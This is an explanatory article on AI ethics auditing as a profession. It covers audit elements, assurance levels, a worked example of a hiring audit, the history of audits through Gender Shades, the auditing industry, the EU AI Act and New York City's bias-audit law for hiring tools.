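# AI ethics auditing as a profession: scope, evidence, independence and public reports

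## What is an AI ethics audit?

An AI ethics audit examines an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated standards on matters such as discrimination, privacy, transparency, safety and human oversight. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the standards and reports a conclusion. Employers, banks and public agencies use AI to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. The people affected can rarely inspect the software themselves, and an audit is one way for someone else to inspect it on their behalf.

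The work has no settled name. Practitioners also use the overlapping terms "algorithmic audit", "responsible AI audit" and "AI assurance". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) uses "algorithmic audit" for anything from a technical test of a system's outputs to a regulator's inspection. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses "AI assurance" for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy, with audits as one of several techniques. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also prefers "assurance", partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

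Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, defines ethics-based auditing as a structured check of an entity's past or present behaviour against ethics principles fixed in advance. He warns that without a shared definition, outsiders will struggle to verify a company's claim that its system has been audited, and the claim may give them a false sense of security.

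### The parts of an audit

Accountants have thought hardest about what distinguishes an audit from an informal review, and AI auditors borrow heavily from them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) lists five elements of an audit: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

The three parties to an audit are the auditor, the auditee (the company or public body whose system or practices the auditor examines) and the people who rely on the result, such as regulators, customers or job applicants. According to *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, at least one of those people must be someone other than the party responsible for what is being examined. Assurance is the confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives the people who rely on it.

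Criteria are the standards, rules or thresholds against which the auditor judges. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) say that an auditor should be able to verify or observe each criterion, and that it should be precise enough to permit an unambiguous answer. They have carried out such audits at the firm BABL AI. Evidence can be documents, test results, system logs or interviews, and the IAASB asks that it be sufficient, relevant and reliable. The opinion is the auditor's formal conclusion on whether the auditee meets the criteria.

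Take away the criteria and the rest stops working. As the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

### What an audit is not

Several neighbouring activities produce reports that look like audit reports.

| Activity | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | An attempt to foresee a system's wider effects | A council lists who might lose out if software screens housing applications |
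| Model evaluation | A measurement of what a model can do or tends to do | A laboratory reports the share of test questions that a model answers truthfully |
| Red-teaming | A deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave | Testers try to coax a chatbot into writing malware |
| Certification | An outside body's statement that an organisation, product or person meets a standard | The US Green Building Council certifies a building's environmental design |
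| Consulting | Advice for the client's own use | A firm helps a bank to draft its AI policy |

An auditor may use an evaluation or a red-team exercise as evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, treats evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. An audit must also give assurance that a claim is accurate or that the auditee meets a standard. A truthfulness score of 82 per cent, for example, is a measurement, and an auditor can use it to reach a verdict only once somebody has decided what score is good enough.

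Lam and colleagues argue that an audit must reach an outcome that other people can act on, such as a pass or a fail, whereas an impact assessment can properly end with a ranked list of concerns. Certification may follow an audit, but it also needs a fixed standard and institutions that protect the certificate's integrity. The IAASB tells accountants who do other work, such as consulting, to avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in their reports.

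AI researchers have used the word "audit" more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on audits of how AI components function together, found that more than half of the documents specified no explicit auditor role and that most auditors were neither external nor independent. It concluded that these audits look more like evaluations. However, over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the finding applies more to the research literature than to what firms sell.

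### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when a bank's internal audit team reviews the bank's credit model. In a second-party audit, a customer or contractor with a stake in the result examines the organisation, as when a hospital inspects a supplier's diagnostic software before renewing the contract. In a third-party audit, an outsider with no stake in the result examines the organisation.

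*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) notes that external auditors often lack access to internal processes, while internal auditors have it but run a greater risk of colluding with the colleagues they examine. The public also gives internal audits little credit, partly because companies rarely share the results, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025).

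Authors disagree about who counts as a third-party auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves the term for auditors whom the auditee did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, and calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor. Lam and colleagues hold that an auditor paid by the auditee can still be independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "third-party audit" alone whether the auditee hired the auditor.

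### How sure the auditor is

Auditors usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a direct opinion on whether the system meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest a material problem.

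Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for AI audits. At the limited level, an auditor with three weeks and access through a programming interface might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the level they equate with reasonable assurance, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its rule for releasing the model. The first conclusion is much weaker because the auditor may have missed a capability that was hard to find in three weeks.

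When accountants examine a company's past accounts, they call reasonable-assurance work an audit and limited-assurance work a review, according to MIA's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), the version that Malaysia's accountancy institute publishes. Brundage and colleagues concede that their own lowest level would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. They keep the word because they think even this much outside checking adds something to self-assessment.

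The IAASB also allows limited assurance to range from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so the label means little without a description of the work. Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is a guarantee. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor took on.

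### Three things to audit

An audit of "the AI" could examine quite different things, and Mökander and colleagues distinguish three. They wrote about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, but the distinction is useful for other kinds of AI too.

A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model. The auditor reviews its management structures, records how the model was developed and identifies who is responsible for what. This requires the deepest access, covering staff, facilities, internal documents and training data. The full report goes to the company's directors and usually stays private.

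A model audit examines the model itself, after its initial training and before anyone builds it into a product. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least four properties: performance across many tasks, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, the difficulty of extracting private training data, and truthfulness. The auditor needs nearly the same access to the model as its developer has, but not unrestricted access to the company.

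An application audit examines a product in the setting where it is used. The auditor first checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model's developer intended. The auditor should then assess the product's effect on people before launch and keep monitoring it afterwards. Outside access to the product is often enough for this work. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of the results made public.

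Much of the work on discrimination belongs in the application audit. A model auditor can find skewed training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the use and the jurisdiction, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Findings from each of the three audits should also inform the others. An application auditor needs to know the model's documented weaknesses, and the developer needs to know what went wrong after deployment.

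### An audit from start to finish

A hypothetical supermarket chain buys software to rank applicants for store-manager jobs. Over a year, 400 women and 600 men apply. The chain wants an application audit.

The audit begins with the engagement, in which the chain and an audit firm agree on the fee, the level of assurance, the access the auditor will have and who will read the result. The firm also checks its past work for conflicts of interest. If its consultants helped tune the software last spring, the firm should turn the job down because it would be judging its own work.

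The next step is to set the scope, which means deciding which version of the software, which jobs, which harms and which months the audit will cover. In interviews, the auditor learns that recruiters open only the first page of each ranked list. This matters because the vendor counts everyone above a certain score as "selected", but an applicant on page two has in practice been turned down. Lam and colleagues use a similar example to show why the people who study the risks have to talk to the people who calculate the statistics.

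Then the criteria. The chain's hiring policy promises "fair treatment", which nobody can test as it stands. The auditor and the chain settle on three requirements:

- The impact ratio for each sex, meaning its selection rate divided by that of the most selected sex, must be at least 0.80.
- A named manager must answer for bias in the software and have the power to change how the chain uses it.
- The chain must have completed a written assessment of the risks of bias.

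Lam and colleagues drew up 14 criteria for New York City's compulsory bias audits under the same three headings: statistics, governance and risk assessment. The law required only the statistics. They added the other two because they doubted a company's figures could be trusted if nobody there was in charge of addressing bias.

An auditor can collect evidence by running tests directly or by checking tests that the auditee ran. Lam and colleagues' procedure relies on checking. This is cheaper at scale, and they argue that auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge them. They also acknowledge that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping. Here the chain submits its figures, and the auditor retrieves the logs and watches an analyst redo the calculation.

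The software put 60 of the 400 women (15 per cent) and 120 of the 600 men (20 per cent) on a first page. The impact ratio is 0.15 divided by 0.20, or 0.75, so the chain fails the first criterion. If the software gave women and men the same chance, luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The chain also fails the second criterion, because the named manager has no say over the software, but it passes the third.

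The auditor reports the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, along with the scope, the level of assurance and a statement of independence. The chain may correct factual errors before publication.

The last stage is follow-up. The auditor can recommend changes, but the company decides whether to make them. The auditor's opinion covers only the version audited, so it can become outdated when the vendor releases a new one. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change.

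### Why ethics is hard to audit

Suppose the chain objects to the first finding. The job advertisement asked for management experience, which 120 of the women and 240 of the men had. The software put exactly half of each of these groups on a first page, and no one without that experience. Experienced women and experienced men had the same chance of appearing there, so the software is even-handed by that test.

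Both calculations are right. To select 18 per cent of each group, the software would have to pick 72 women and 108 men, which is 60 per cent of the experienced women and 45 per cent of the experienced men. No ranking can pass both tests as long as a larger share of the men have experience and the software picks only experienced people. Choosing between the tests means deciding whether the experience requirement is fair. People will disagree about that if the chain has spent twenty years promoting mostly men, and more data won't settle the disagreement.

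Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness exclude one another and that choosing between them is a question of values. Accountants face a mild form of the same problem. The IAASB observes that one person might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor cannot avoid the choice by keeping the criteria vague or by offering only limited assurance. Vague expectations are not suitable criteria, and criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

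A criterion that everybody accepts can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Mökander and colleagues discuss TruthfulQA, a test that gives a model a percentage score based on its answers to 817 questions from 38 fields. They caution that a model with a high score may still be untruthful in a specialised field.

Researchers disagree about how precisely to define an audit in advance. Lam and colleagues want a narrow scope and fixed criteria, so that readers can compare one audit with another. Mökander and colleagues think compliance checks alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, which have many uses and had no settled standards when they wrote, so they add open-ended searches for risk. In the supermarket example, an auditor who tested only for sex discrimination could pass software that ranked every applicant over fifty near the bottom. But an open-ended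 search cannot by itself produce an audit opinion, so it probably belongs early on, before anyone fixes the criteria.

Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing brings hidden choices into the open, where people can contest them, but they do not claim that an audit can make a system ethical in any universal sense. The supermarket, for example, had to replace "fair treatment" with 0.80, and an applicant who thinks that number is too low can now challenge it.

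## How did AI ethics auditing become a routine paid service?

The first people to audit algorithms worked outside the companies they examined, usually without asking permission. They took the method and the word "audit" from social scientists who tested landlords and employers for racial discrimination.

### Testing landlords and employers

In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to measure discrimination in their own communities (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*). The groups had few civil rights laws to enforce, so they needed facts to persuade people. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large studies in which testers posed as tenants and homebuyers. These studies showed that discrimination against Black applicants was common across the country and influenced federal policy.

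Later researchers replaced the testers with written job applications. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with invented CVs, four to each employer, under names that suggested a Black or a white applicant. The CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50 per cent more callbacks. Researchers can make two CVs identical apart from the name, so the cause of a gap is much easier to identify than with two human testers, who always differ in ways the researcher can't control.

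A CV study is limited because it measures only one step in hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. An audit of hiring software has the same weakness if, unlike the supermarket's audit, it doesn't cover how recruiters use the results.

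### Turning the method on algorithms

In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed using audit studies on internet platforms. Their opening example was Sabre, the flight-booking system that American Airlines built with IBM. Travel agents noticed that it often listed an American Airlines flight first even when other flights were shorter and cheaper. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was why the airline had built the system. In 1984 a US regulator required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

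Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for a modern platform. What an algorithm does depends on the data people feed into it, and expert programmers had argued in public about what Reddit's ranking code did even though anyone could read it. They described five ways to investigate:

- In a code audit, researchers read the program itself.
- In a non-invasive user audit, they ask users what the platform showed them, or collect users' search results.
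- In a scraping audit, they send the platform repeated queries and record the answers.
- In a sock-puppet audit, they write programs that pose as different kinds of user.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans do the posing.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising, partly for a legal reason. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act restricts unauthorised access to computers, and a company could argue that an automated query broke its terms of use. Paying a person to type in the same query seemed much safer, though they admitted that this difference was absurd.

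The housing researchers had wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no individual landlord mattered much. An algorithm auditor usually examines one company, because a single search engine, for example, may have nearly the whole market. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected algorithm audits to have an "inherently oppositional character", with well-funded companies fighting back. The one exception they allowed was that a company with nothing to hide might agree to an audit for publicity or to build trust. Much of the later industry grew out of such voluntary audits.

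### Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit is still an adversarial one, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assessed each person's skin type.

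*Gender Shades* found that the three products were right 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall, but were much less accurate for darker-skinned women. Error rates for this group ran from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the photographs but at least 61 per cent of the errors.

The African parliaments' photographs tended to be of lower quality, which could have explained the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone, which were sharp, evenly lit and covered a wide range of skin types.

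They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
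| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, IBM in 66 days. Their software became more accurate overall, not only for darker-skinned women. Public naming seems to have worked, but Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, since nobody had tested them in 2017. The 2018 paper also described the photographs in enough detail for a company to rebuild the set and tune its software to it.

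IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence. Both figures are correct, but anyone who saw only IBM's would have thought the product much more accurate.

The audit was also narrow, and a company can fix the task an audit criticized while leaving a more dangerous one alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on tasks that included checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces.

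### Moving the audit inside the company

Outside auditors usually examine a product after launch, when it may already have hurt someone. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that companies audit their own systems before launch, using their published AI principles as the criteria. The proposed audit has five stages, each of which produces a set of documents.

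| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview findings; overview of the system |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records, or have missing ones written | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
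| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet does something similar for a dataset. The list of possible failures comes from aerospace, where engineers work out how a design could fail before anyone flies in it. The design history file, which comes from the medical device industry, holds the records from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

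Raji and colleagues try the method on two invented products, one of which is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. During mapping, the auditors notice that the booth could exclude people with autism and people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs. Testing then shows that the booth works less well for some groups. The company could retrain it on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on.

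The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a child from a family that would have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. An audit of this product might lead the company to cancel it.

The best argument for internal auditing is the chance to stop a product before launch, which an outside auditor who publishes a year later can't do. But Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can turn into reputation management. Their framework also doesn't give engineers a limit on how far apart two groups' results can be before the product fails. Raji and colleagues say only that the field should develop such thresholds, so a company could complete every document in the table without having a standard its product could fail.

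### Who sells audits

By the early 2020s companies were also paying outsiders for audits. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), one of the first specialist auditing firms. Its competitor pymetrics paid the academics Wilson and Mislove to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that both companies drew criticism for how they presented the results.

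Specialists such as ORCAA and BABL AI now compete with the Big Four accounting firms, law firms and general consultancies. Software vendors sell subscriptions to tools that test for bias, privacy problems or unexplainable results. For certification, the engineers' association IEEE has a programme called CertifAIEd, and the non-profit ForHumanity writes criteria for others to audit against.

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed people at 23 organisations for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, which gives a rough idea of who does this work. Seven of the organisations were AI ethics consultancies, five were software companies, three were law firms and three were general consultancies. The other five were companies in finance, insurance, retail and telecommunications that audited their own systems. Thirteen of the 23 were start-ups.

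Few estimates cover the whole market, and they depend heavily on what is counted. In November 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms in the country, only 84 of them specialists, supplied AI assurance and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. The count includes suppliers of testing tools and advice, so the market for audits alone must be much smaller.

### What paid auditors do

Two studies examined the people doing this work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, including campaigners, academics and regulators. They interviewed leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had personally worked on an audit. Schiff and colleagues approached 100 auditors between April and August 2022 and interviewed 34 of them, in seven countries.

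The two studies agree on a good deal, but neither used a random sample. Ninety of the survey's respondents were in the United States, and Schiff and colleagues interviewed only people in the private sector, in English or Spanish. Both studies also describe the trade in its first few years.

Clients mostly bought audits because they expected regulation. The next most common motive was reputation, often after a public scandal, though auditors also described executives who cared about the issue for its own sake. One auditor in Singapore said that clients who began out of fear soon realised that they didn't want to use bad models anyway. In the survey, however, 89 per cent of respondents agreed that companies act on AI ethics only under public pressure.

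Companies also had reasons to avoid audits. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers preferred not to know whether a model discriminated, because knowing might make the company legally liable. An audit lead at a social media company said managers feared that if they looked for a problem, they would find one and have to fix it.

Auditors spent most of their time identifying risks, with questionnaires and scorecards, and checking models. Checking a model could mean reviewing how the client chose its data, comparing results between groups, or setting up a dashboard to track changes after launch. Jobs took from a few weeks to more than a year. Some auditors also built their own models to improve the client's accuracy or fairness scores, which is hard to reconcile with judging the client's work as an outsider.

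Auditors focused mainly on things they could count. In the survey, more than three-quarters of auditors checked a system's statistical accuracy and fairness, and as many checked its training data. Only about half checked whether people had a way to report harm or appeal a decision. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors talked mainly to data scientists, risk managers and executives, and seldom to members of the public. An auditor who never speaks to a rejected applicant will probably miss problems that don't show up in the client's data.

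Real audits followed the stages that Raji and colleagues set out fairly closely, but auditors wrote whatever suited the client and the job rather than the documents they proposed. Only 7 per cent of the surveyed auditors used a standard framework and tools. Nearly every audit that Schiff and colleagues heard about ended in a technical report, almost always written for the client's own staff.

Auditors complained most about the following obstacles:

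- **Unwilling clients.** The survey's auditors ranked reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that the client never made, and 65 per cent lacked a commitment from clients to fix what the audit found within a set time.
- **Poor access.** Among auditors working as contractors, 58 per cent lacked data or technical access that they needed. No internal auditor reported this problem.
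- **Missing records.** Some clients had no list of the models they used and could not find the data behind them, so auditors spent much of their time persuading them to keep basic records.
- **Unclear rules.** Clients asked auditors how to interpret new laws, and the auditors often had to answer that the regulators didn't know either.

One British auditor told Schiff and colleagues that her clients were "nowhere near ready" for an audit. Many interviewees doubted that their own work was "true" auditing, and few had a clear way of telling whether an audit had succeeded. Their doubts seem justified, since many of the projects had no fixed criteria and produced no conclusions for anyone but the client. Schiff and colleagues think it is too early to call this a failure, because someone had to work out methods before anyone could standardise them. That is a fair defence of the auditors, but it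 doesn't help job applicants who are told in the meantime that the software has been "audited".

### Waiting for the law

When Schiff and colleagues interviewed auditors, New York City had already passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, but the auditors most often mentioned the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft. Companies were paying for help with the proposed rules, and the auditors expected those rules to create most of their future business.

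The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a "high-risk" AI system on the European market. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

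For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the company that built the system does the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows the product meets the requirements, and that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. The vendor of the supermarket's ranking software could complete these steps without anyone outside the company examining the product.

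There are two main exceptions. Companies that sell certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they fully follow official European standards or specifications. Existing product law determines whether companies need an outside assessor for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts.

So the Act creates a great deal of work but little compulsory third-party auditing. Vendors may well pay consultants who help prepare the paperwork and call this work an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about audits, requiring the largest online platforms to pay for an independent one every year.

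An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also delayed the work by postponing the duties. Those for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. One auditor had predicted in 2022 that companies "will not feel the heat for several years", and another said that clients set aside no real budget for AI ethics because no well-defined regulation made them. If they were right about how clients think, a vendor of hiring software can now put off the expense for another sixteen months.

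## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software since July 2023, more than four years before the European duties begin. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city's law was the first in the world to make companies audit commercial algorithms for bias and publish the results.

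The City Council passed *Local Law 144* in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, wrote two drafts of the detailed rules before adopting a final version in April 2023. Much of what happened afterwards resulted from the wording of those rules.

### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives that phrase a narrow meaning. A tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

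- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, for instance by a recruiter

For the law to apply, a computer must also have determined at least some of the tool's inputs and how much weight they get. This excludes a filter that follows only a recruiter's own rules. The law also seems to exclude software that searches the web for people to invite, because the city's rules define a candidate as someone who has already applied for a specific job.

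It isn't obvious whether the supermarket's ranking software would count. Recruiters read the applications on the first page and choose among them, so the chain could say that the ranking is one factor of several. But for an applicant on page two, the ranking is the only factor. The chain would decide this itself, and it wouldn't have to register the tool or its reasoning with the city.

An employer that does use a covered tool has three duties, each with a notable gap.

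| Duty | What the employer must do | What the employer need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Have an independent auditor test the tool for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, no more than a year before using it | Have anyone test for differences by age, disability or pregnancy |
| Publication | Post a summary of the results on its website, with the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool | Publish the whole audit or file it with the city |
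| Notice | Tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses | Offer applicants another way to apply |

The gap in the last row is that the notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but DCWP's rules say employers do not have to provide one. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), describes the option to request an alternative as a right to "opt out".

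The law also doesn't require employers to act on what the audit finds. Under Local Law 144, an employer can keep using a tool after an auditor reports a large disparity. Rejected applicants can still sue under discrimination law, and a separate agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, can still enforce it.

The Rules of the City of New York set fines at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year of daily use would cost about $546,000 if the city found out about it.

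### How the auditor measures bias

The auditor starts with each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants whom the employer moves forward after using the tool. The auditor then turns these rates into impact ratios, as the supermarket's auditor did. The rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have their own ratio.

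Some tools give applicants a score, and the employer decides what score is good enough. For these tools, the auditor calculates the impact ratio using scoring rates instead of selection rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the data.

The median is an odd cutoff, because few employers interview half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, the audit will not show the disparity that matters, which is in who gets interviewed.

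Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at the audit firm Holistic AI, made a general version of this argument in *Local Law 144* before the rules were final. DCWP had first proposed comparing groups' average scores and then switched to the median. Filippi and colleagues argued that neither measure can reliably detect bias because neither reflects the whole range of scores.

The supermarket's threshold of 0.80 comes from a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), the guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb", so a ratio slightly above or below 0.80 neither proves nor rules out illegal discrimination.

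Local Law 144 uses the federal calculation but omits the threshold. To show employers what an audit looks like, DCWP's rules include invented results for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit". In the example, the impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain part of their low ratio, but the rules would require nothing further even if the group were much larger.

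### How pooled data can reverse the result

Suppose a vendor sells one tool to two employers. Employer A is hiring many people and selects a large share of its applicants, most of whom are women. Employer B selects far fewer, and most of its applicants are men.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
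| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 1.00 |

At each employer, women are three-quarters as likely as men to get through. But when the audit pools the two sets of applicants, 39 per cent of women get through, compared with 28 per cent of men. This gives women a ratio of 1.00 and men a ratio of 0.72, so a reader would conclude that the tool may be unfair to men.

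The arithmetic is correct. Four-fifths of the women applied to the employer that selects nearly half of its applicants, while four-fifths of the men applied to the one that rejects most of them, so the pooled figures mainly reflect where people applied. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single employer. For example, employer A might select half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, while employer B selects a fifth of each. If 80 per cent of the women applied to A and 80 per cent of the men applied to B, the pooled selection rates would be 44 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. Men would then have an impact ratio of 0.59, although neither employer treats them differently.

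DCWP's rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers, and in their main worked example the vendor collects the data and gives it to an auditor. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, and sharing one audit among many clients is cheaper. But the published summary doesn't have to show any employer's own figures, or how much of the data came from that employer. An auditor could avoid this problem by calculating the ratio for each client before combining the data.

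The two-employer example is invented, and there is no public evidence on how often a reversal happens, because the published audits don't contain the figures needed to check. Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit. They also found many identical numbers in audits posted by different employers, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all published results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. This may be legal, but it means that an applicant to JetBlue may be reading results based on people who applied to Pfizer.

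### How many audits employers published

Very few employers published audit results. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes an early search by the *Cybersecurity Law Report* that found results from five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

Wright and colleagues searched more systematically. They had students visit the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, and spend up to 30 minutes on each site looking for audit reports and notices. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers to ask for corrections. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice.

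Not all of those employers were hiring in the city. Of the 267 that had a job open in the area the law covers, 14 (5 per cent) had an audit report and 12 (4 per cent) had a notice, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The students may have missed some because of the half-hour limit, but the rules require the summary to be "clear and conspicuous", and one that takes more than half an hour to find hardly meets that standard.

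Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending 18 months and hundreds of hours finding audits and extracting the data. Two of the six team members were from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 employers and vendors. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit in the collection.

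The search was hard partly because the city keeps no public register of audits. Employers posted them on careers pages, in privacy policies or in individual job advertisements. Some replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results were lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

### What the audits reported

In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger set, found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each report contains many ratios. The 13 reports held 386 ratios, about 30 each, so a failure rate of 4 per cent averages roughly one low ratio per report.

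All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where some of the groups are very small. None came from comparing men with women overall. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

The bigger difficulty is that auditors often didn't know applicants' race or sex. In 83 per cent of audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for more than half of them. The rules require the auditor to state how many people this affects and leave them out of the calculation.

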